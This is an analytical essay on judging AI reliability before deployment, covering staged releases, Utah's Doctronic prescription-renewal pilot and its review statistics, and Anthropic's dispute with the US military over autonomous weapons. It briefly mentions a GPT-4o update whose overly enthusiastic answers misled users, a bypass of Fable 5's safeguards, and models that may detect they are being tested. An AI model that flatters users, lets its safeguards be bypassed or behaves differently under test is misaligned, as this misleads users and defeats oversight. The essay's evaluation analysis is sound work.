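Delaying a useful model also delays its benefits. If the model with ten million uses a day needs another 30 days of work to fix its failures, releasing it now would mean about 3,000 failures in 300 million uses. If each use saves a minute, waiting would lose users five million hours, or about 1,700 hours for each failure avoided. That is far too much time to lose to prevent a clumsy sentence. But if each failure is an unchecked wrong dose, the delay would prevent about 150 serious injuries, which a hospital could hardly justify by the minutes saved. If doctors' errors would injure even more people during the delay, releasing the model now would again be the better choice.

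The harm from delaying a release also depends on what people can use instead. ChatGPT users already had the previous version of GPT-4o, so they would have lost very little from another week of testing. The testers' doubts were vague, but OpenAI could have checked them with little harm to users, so its decision to release is hard to defend even without hindsight. The public lost more when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much more capable than the company's other models. Anthropic reduced that loss by giving access to the partners whose work it considered most urgent.

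The argument for a limited release is that real users try things testers don't think of. Both cases only partly support this. Amazon was among Anthropic's partners, so a longer trial of Fable 5's safeguards with partners might have exposed the bypass before the public launch. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, but drew the wrong conclusion because it measured approval. A limited release is useful only if the developer measures what could go wrong and is willing to stop.

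Learning from a release also puts the risk on people who may not have agreed to it. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, so users had no particular reason to distrust the model's more enthusiastic responses to their plans. A trial with volunteers would be fairer to users, but it wouldn't protect anyone else. If criminals had used Fable 5 to break into a hospital's computers, patients would have suffered even if they had never used the model. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm either. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't reverse decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

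Competition gives developers a reason not to delay releases, and their frameworks make some allowance for it. Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A single release may add little risk when similar models are already available, but if every company reasons this way, each release makes the next easier to justify, and the total risk can keep growing.

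There is little evidence that competition decided either case. Anthropic appears to have had a clear lead in cybersecurity when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that a leading company can wait for at least a few months. OpenAI attributed the GPT-4o launch to users' reactions and did not mention rivals, though a company has little reason to admit to such pressure. OpenAI has since accepted some trade-offs for safety. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published after the Hugging Face break-in, describes new safeguards that would guide the pace of the company's work, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

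## Deciding when a model may renew prescriptions alone

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Normally only licensed professionals may do this, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. Its agreement with Doctronic sets out a staged release, in which physicians check every renewal at first and only a small sample later.

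### How a renewal works

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out a procedure for an AI to renew prescriptions. All the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025, despite its title. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. The AI then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and recent blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

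The system passes the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, if the case is too complex for the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

Escalating a case is a form of abstention, and it works only if something in the available information points to the danger. A critique in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), argues that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record may contain but Surescripts does not: kidney and liver tests, blood pressure readings, hospital discharge notes, and diagnoses that the patient doesn't mention.

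The memorandum isn't quite right in replying that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the memorandum itself proposes that patients taking them should have current laboratory results on file. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that, as Nonalgorithmic points out, needs blood tests to be used safely.

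### What the first 250 reviews count

The signed agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts differ on what the figure of 250 refers to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a JAMA Health Forum article from March 2026, gives the figure as a number of patients, which matches the agreement. Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 renewal decisions in each drug class, and Deseret News (2026) reported 250 refills across all nine classes.

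The signed agreement requires 250 patients in total for Phase 1, but it lets the director of the state's AI office change the protocol in writing. Doctronic seems to have used the stricter count, 250 for each drug class, since the launch. The drug list attached to the agreement has nine classes, so this count requires 2,250 reviewed renewals before every class can leave Phase 1.

The stricter count is much better, because 250 patients spread evenly over nine classes would leave only about 28 in each. A system that made no errors in 28 renewals could still have an error rate of 10% in that class. The list also ranges from melatonin and hay fever tablets to drugs that can cause fatal bleeding, and a good record with the first kind is weak evidence of safety with the second.

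### What the thresholds can show

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%. At that rate, a service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a month would make 120 errors a month. If the 1,000 renewals in Phase 2 were also free of errors, the limit would fall to 0.24%.

That lower limit assumes the system stays the same throughout, but Doctronic's proposal says the company will use clinical outcomes to further train the AI and will regularly update its guidelines and safety settings.

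The agreement also sets no minimum for how often the AI approves requests or how often physicians agree with it, though it requires Doctronic to measure both. If physicians found ten errors in the first 250 renewals, the protocol has no rule for deciding whether Phase 2 could begin. The state can cancel the pilot at any time, but it hasn't said in advance what would make it do so.

Phase 3 would be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and gets ten of them wrong. A random sample of 5% has a 60% chance of missing all ten errors, and a sample of 10% has a 35% chance. Physicians could use the same review time better by checking every blood thinner renewal and very few renewals of hay fever tablets.

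### The first results

Utah has published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed that 9%. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate.

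For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Passed the case on | This was appropriate | 193 |
| Passed the case on | This was too cautious | 87 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* warns that the sample was small. If the 91% came from 250 recommendations, for example, its Wilson interval would be 87% to 94%.

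The 97% is generous because the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, not the 655 the first had approved, some of which a second physician might have questioned. If two reviewers each approved 90% of renewals at random, this method would still show 99% agreement with the AI. The company uses the 97% in public, but the 91% is the fairer measure of how often a physician would have signed the renewal on the evidence the AI had gathered.

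### Agreement and correctness

A physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have developed kidney disease since their last prescription and haven't been told, or don't think to mention it. The AI finds nothing unusual and recommends renewal, and the physician approves based on the information the AI collected. All 30 cases count as agreements, although a recent blood test would have shown that the dose was too high. The physician also knows the AI's recommendation before deciding, which may make approval more likely.

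A disagreement isn't always the AI's mistake. The second physician approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. If so, even a perfect system might not agree with reviewers much more than 91% of the time. The slides are good evidence that the AI's decisions resemble those of Doctronic's physicians. Checking whether the decisions are right would require comparing them with full medical records and patient outcomes.

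Doctronic's most impressive figure, 99.2% agreement, comes from a different test, in which company researchers compared the AI with physicians on 500 online urgent-care visits. The treatment plans matched in all but four visits, and the Wilson interval for the disagreement rate runs from 0.3% to 2%. Utah's Department of Commerce has described the figure as agreement on prescriptions, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), but the visits were for new complaints, not renewals.

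The standard for a match also seems to have been lenient. The AI's leading diagnosis differed from the physician's in 95 visits (19%), but only four treatment plans differed, so at least 91 patients had plans that counted as matching even though the diagnoses did not. That can be reasonable, because a cold and a mild sinus infection may both call for rest and painkillers. Agreeing on such a plan is much easier than deciding whether a patient should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days. The physicians in the pilot were also answering a stricter question, whether they had enough information to renew. These differences could easily account for the gap between 99.2% and 91%, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the AI got worse.

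### The call for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

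The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to look at the data with them.

That is a fair answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, though a physician who can't see a blood test is only a partial safeguard. It also leaves open the harder question of what evidence would justify removing the physician. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, took a milder position than the board and asked for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

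The board's concerns had some effect. In its May memorandum, the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. It also proposed that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel see a physician after about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year after that. But it decided not to require access to a patient's medical record. Doctronic would have to recommend this access, or offer a free video appointment, and record the reason if the patient declined both.

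### The case for starting now

Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The state's memorandum cites estimates that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking medicines as prescribed and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic charges $4 and can respond in minutes. Its founders argue that "the status quo is the biggest risk," as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

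The figure of 125,000 deaths overstates what faster renewals could prevent, because people also stop taking drugs when they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford them. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, because the state planned to measure most of them in later phases.

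A better argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals are often careless too. The memorandum describes covering clinicians who approve queued requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can already give an emergency refill using only the dispensing history. It acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them. Old test results and trends also matter most in chronic illness.

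An invented example shows how much depends on the error rate. Suppose 10,000 people each renew one prescription through the service. Without it, 500 of them would have run out of their drug, and one in 100 of those would have become seriously ill. The service therefore prevents five serious illnesses. If 1.2% of its renewals are unsafe and one in 20 of those causes serious harm, it also causes six. If only 0.3% are unsafe, it causes one or two. A clean record in 250 renewals can't distinguish between these cases. (The true balance would be somewhat better for the AI, because physicians would have made some of the same mistakes.)

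Improving access is also a much stronger reason to offer the service than to remove the physician. Patients in Phase 1 already get a cheap renewal without an appointment. Moving to Phase 2 would save them the wait for a physician's review and save Doctronic the cost of it. Those savings could become important if the service grew until there weren't enough physicians to review every renewal, but at a few hundred renewals a month there is little reason to hurry.

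### The Food and Drug Administration

Federal regulators have not stepped in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software, while the states license the people who practise medicine. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice and therefore a matter for the states. Some experts think the AI falls under the FDA's authority because it directly affects decisions about care. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. Perrone describes the agency's approach as hands-off.

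Utah can't waive federal law, and its agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permits it needs. The case for FDA oversight will get stronger as the pilot advances. Federal law exempts from this oversight some software that advises a health professional who can check the reasons for the advice. The exemption could arguably cover a system that sends every recommendation to a physician, but it would be hard to apply to one that sends renewals straight to a pharmacy.

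No federal body has yet set an acceptable error rate for such a system or checked Doctronic's figures. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch and is mostly relying on the company's word. Other states, including Texas and Wyoming, are also waiving rules for AI, so a company could face a different standard in each.

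### Where the pilot stands in late 2026

No renewals appear to be fully automatic yet. In January, Fortune (2026) described Doctronic's system as prescribing with "no doctor required", but physicians were still reviewing every order in July. At that time, Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

Later figures suggest that this was optimistic. Data that journalists obtained from the state, summarised by Nonalgorithmic, show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. If the stricter count applies to completed renewals, at most two of the nine drug classes could have reached 250 by then, and none could have reached the 1,250 needed for Phase 3.

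The 600 is also far below 72% of 2,317, which is about 1,670. The 72% probably covers only the requests that passed the identity and prescription checks, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all patients who get a renewal.

The state has begun checking the company's results with ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number of renewals reviewed. The rate would be about 0.6% even if all 2,317 requests were reviewed, and more than 2% if only the renewals that the AI completed were reviewed. These are concerns, not injuries, and Doctronic reports no adverse events. But the agreement requires the company to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient hospitalised with internal bleeding after a renewal may never tell the company.

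The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended it. Utah has also widened the programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems that have joined. According to *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026), the state now also allows an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots have outside evaluators, which corrects one of the main weaknesses of the first pilot.

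### What stronger evidence looks like

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure errors in real care without relying on agreement with the AI. The study followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Others worked without it. Independent physicians then looked for errors in a sample of visits from both groups.

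Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that using it in all of Penda's clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000. These figures are useful because the comparison group shows how often clinicians make errors without the AI. The evidence that patients' health improved was much weaker, and since the physicians judged errors from written records, better note-taking may explain part of the difference. OpenAI also helped to run the study. The clinicians made every decision themselves, so the result supports using AI to check clinicians' decisions, not to replace clinicians.

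Utah could adapt this design by assigning eligible requests at random to the AI alone or to a physician working in the usual way. Independent physicians would then judge each renewal from the patient's full medical record without knowing who had approved it. Meanwhile, a pharmacist could hold back any dangerous renewal. If physicians make unsafe renewals 1% of the time, the trial would need about 2,300 renewals in each group, or 4,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an unsafe-renewal rate of 2% for the AI. That total is about twice the number of requests Doctronic received in its first nine months.

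## The dispute over reliability in autonomous weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered such models too unreliable. The developer was the more cautious side in this dispute, unlike Doctronic, which wanted to hand decisions to its AI sooner than many doctors did.

### Anthropic's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the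 Department on research to improve reliability, but the Department had not accepted.

This objection is mainly about timing, and better models could overcome it. But Amodei also wrote that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist today, so a model that passed a reliability test would answer only part of the objection.

Anthropic also refused, for a different reason, to allow mass surveillance of Americans, a problem that a more accurate model would make worse. Amodei called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values and warned that powerful AI can assemble scattered data into a full picture of anyone's life.

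### The Department's position and its rules

The Department of Defense wants to use AI for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts include this term, and on 24 February gave Anthropic three days to accept it. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), Emil Michael, who helped lead the negotiations, later said that the military must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". The Department regarded Anthropic's terms as an infringement on the military's authority because it believed that the law and the armed forces, not the supplier, should determine how the military uses a model.

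The Department can demand this right without believing that Claude is ready for autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, interprets the Department's policy as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that the military has deployed one. The two sides may therefore have agreed about how reliable present models are and disagreed only about who should judge their reliability.

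The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the Department's rules for autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

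Under the directive, developers must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. If a weapon changes after the initial tests, it must be tested again. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before use in the field. Some weapons that an operator supervises are exempt from this review, such as those defending a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

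These rules cover much of what worried Amodei, but outsiders can't easily tell how well they work. The Department has said little about how it applies them, according to DefenseScoop (2026). In October, a congressional watchdog found that the Department's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

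The rules may also change soon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive by early September, but the Department does not seem to have published a replacement for the 2023 text.

### The designation and the courts

On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Department then ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. Bot Mutiny summarises the reasons Michael gave in a memorandum. Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses, it could alter its models and their safeguards, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Michael wrote that the last episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

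The Department therefore had its own worry about reliability. Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong target, while the Department feared that the model would become unavailable in the middle of an operation. Testing a model for mistakes wouldn't settle the Department's concern, because that concern is about the supplier's future conduct.

On 27 August, a federal court in California set aside one designation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one, under a different, broader law from 2018. The majority held that a supplier can pose a risk without bad motives and noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. The outcome of the appeal did not depend on how often Claude makes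 mistakes.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing. The Department has already found other suppliers. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Claims Journal.

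Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each signed a contract with the Department in July 2025. Each contract was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The contracts predate Hegseth's January order, so their original terms don't show whether OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to allow any lawful use of their models. Amodei wrote that the Department would contract only with companies that did, which suggests that any company signing new terms since then has agreed to this. But a company could agree without considering its models reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

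### A claim without a number

"Not reliable enough" implies an error rate above some limit. Amodei's statement gives neither the rate nor the limit, and it doesn't describe a test. It also covers every kind of fully autonomous weapon, although shooting down missiles over open sea is a very different task from finding soldiers in a town.

The directive doesn't contain a number either. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but does not define "acceptable". It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Michael, who helped negotiate with Anthropic, now holds that post, so he should be able to say what "reliable enough" means. If the Department has set such thresholds, it doesn't seem to have made them public.

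The Department has a good reason for some secrecy, since an enemy who knows when a weapon will not fire can exploit that. But it could have shown Anthropic the thresholds in confidence, because Claude was already running on its classified networks.

Anthropic could reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use the weapon. This reasonable principle supports the weaker claim that nobody has shown these models to be reliable enough. General tests also give some grounds for doubt, such as the models' trouble with pictures in the simple tasks described earlier. But how well a model counts coffee mugs is poor evidence of how well it would identify tanks, and a weapon could combine a language model with other software built to identify targets.

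### What a test would need

A test has to define at least two errors: attacking the wrong target and failing to attack the right one. A low rate of wrong attacks means little without the rate of missed targets, because a weapon that never fires would never hit a civilian.

The table gives an invented example. A weapon attacks 95% of the enemy vehicles it detects and 1% of the civilian ones. Human operators, working from the same images, attack 70% of the enemy vehicles and 0.5% of the civilian ones. The test range has 500 vehicles of each kind. The town has 20 enemy vehicles and 980 civilian ones.

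| | Weapon, test range | Weapon, town | Human operators, town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles attacked | 475 | 19 | 14 |
| Enemy vehicles missed | 25 | 1 | 6 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Share of attacks that hit civilians | 1% | 34% | 26% |

The weapon is equally accurate on the test range and in the town, but in the town a third of its attacks hit civilians because there are many more civilian vehicles there. A developer who reported only that 99% of attacks on the test range hit the enemy would badly mislead a commander in the town.

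Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as the wrong target, which can be hard. Tan gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, so two graders could score the same attack differently.

Test conditions need to be close to combat, with smoke, damaged sensors, jammed communications and frightened civilians who behave unpredictably. The test should cover the whole weapon, not only the model inside it. Testers also need to check whether the model detects that it is being tested.

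An enemy who adapts makes test results much harder to interpret, because the error rate depends on the mix of inputs and the enemy can change that mix. Suppose a weapon misses 4% of ordinary tanks but 90% of tanks covered by a certain cheap net. If 1% of the tanks in the test are covered, the weapon misses about 5% overall. If the enemy then covers half its tanks, the weapon misses 47%.

In a better test, a team playing the enemy would study the weapon's mistakes, change tactics and try again over several rounds. The developer would report the error rate for every round. The directive also requires proof that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming would help against the nets, but the corrected version would need testing again.

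The test should also include people. Amodei contrasts autonomous weapons with the critical judgement of trained troops but doesn't say how often troops attack the wrong target. A fair trial would give soldiers and the weapon the same scenes, time to decide and rules. In the example, the trial would need about 4,700 civilian vehicles per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 0.5% and 1%, assuming the cases are independent.

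Different soldiers often make different mistakes, but a thousand drones running the same model may all mistake the same kind of ambulance for a military truck. The trial should therefore report results for the kinds of target and place where the model performs worst, as well as the average.

### Who should decide when a weapon is ready

One argument for letting a supplier such as Anthropic withhold its model is that the company has trained and tested the model and can see failures that a customer may not discover until later. Another is that the civilians who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the contract. A needless refusal is also less serious than a strike on the wrong target, because it only delays a weapon, while the strike cannot be reversed. Anthropic also stated its terms openly, accepted that the Department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the switch.

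The practical case for refusing is weaker, however, if the Department turns to a rival's model that is no more reliable. The refusal would then protect nobody, though it would still keep Anthropic from taking part in something it considers unsafe.

The best argument for leaving the decision to the government is that choosing an acceptable error rate isn't a purely technical matter. In the example, replacing the human operators with the weapon would destroy five more enemy vehicles and hit five more civilian ones. No test can show whether that is better, because the answer depends on what the enemy vehicles would otherwise do, what other weapons are available and what the law of war permits. The armed forces know more about the first two than a supplier does, and elected leaders answer to the public for the choice. Giving a few companies a veto would move that choice to unelected executives.

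This argument depends on how good the government's own process is. The directive's approvals come from inside the Department, which is under pressure to move fast. It plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). That deadline doesn't commit the Department to using fully autonomous weapons, but it gives officials a reason to want favourable test results. The watchdog's findings are another reason not to rely on internal rules alone.

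Both arguments are partly right because they concern different questions. Anthropic is well placed to report how its model fails, and it can reasonably decline a contract for a use it thinks unsafe. It has a much weaker claim to decide what error rate a country should accept in war, or to interrupt a system that soldiers already depend on. The Department has the stronger claim to set that rate, but it should do so before the tests and let someone outside the programme check the results. The joint research that Anthropic offered could have produced the missing figures without first settling who would have the final say.

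Congress could also set limits. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A commander with that authority would still need to know how often the weapon attacks the wrong target in conditions like those of the coming operation.
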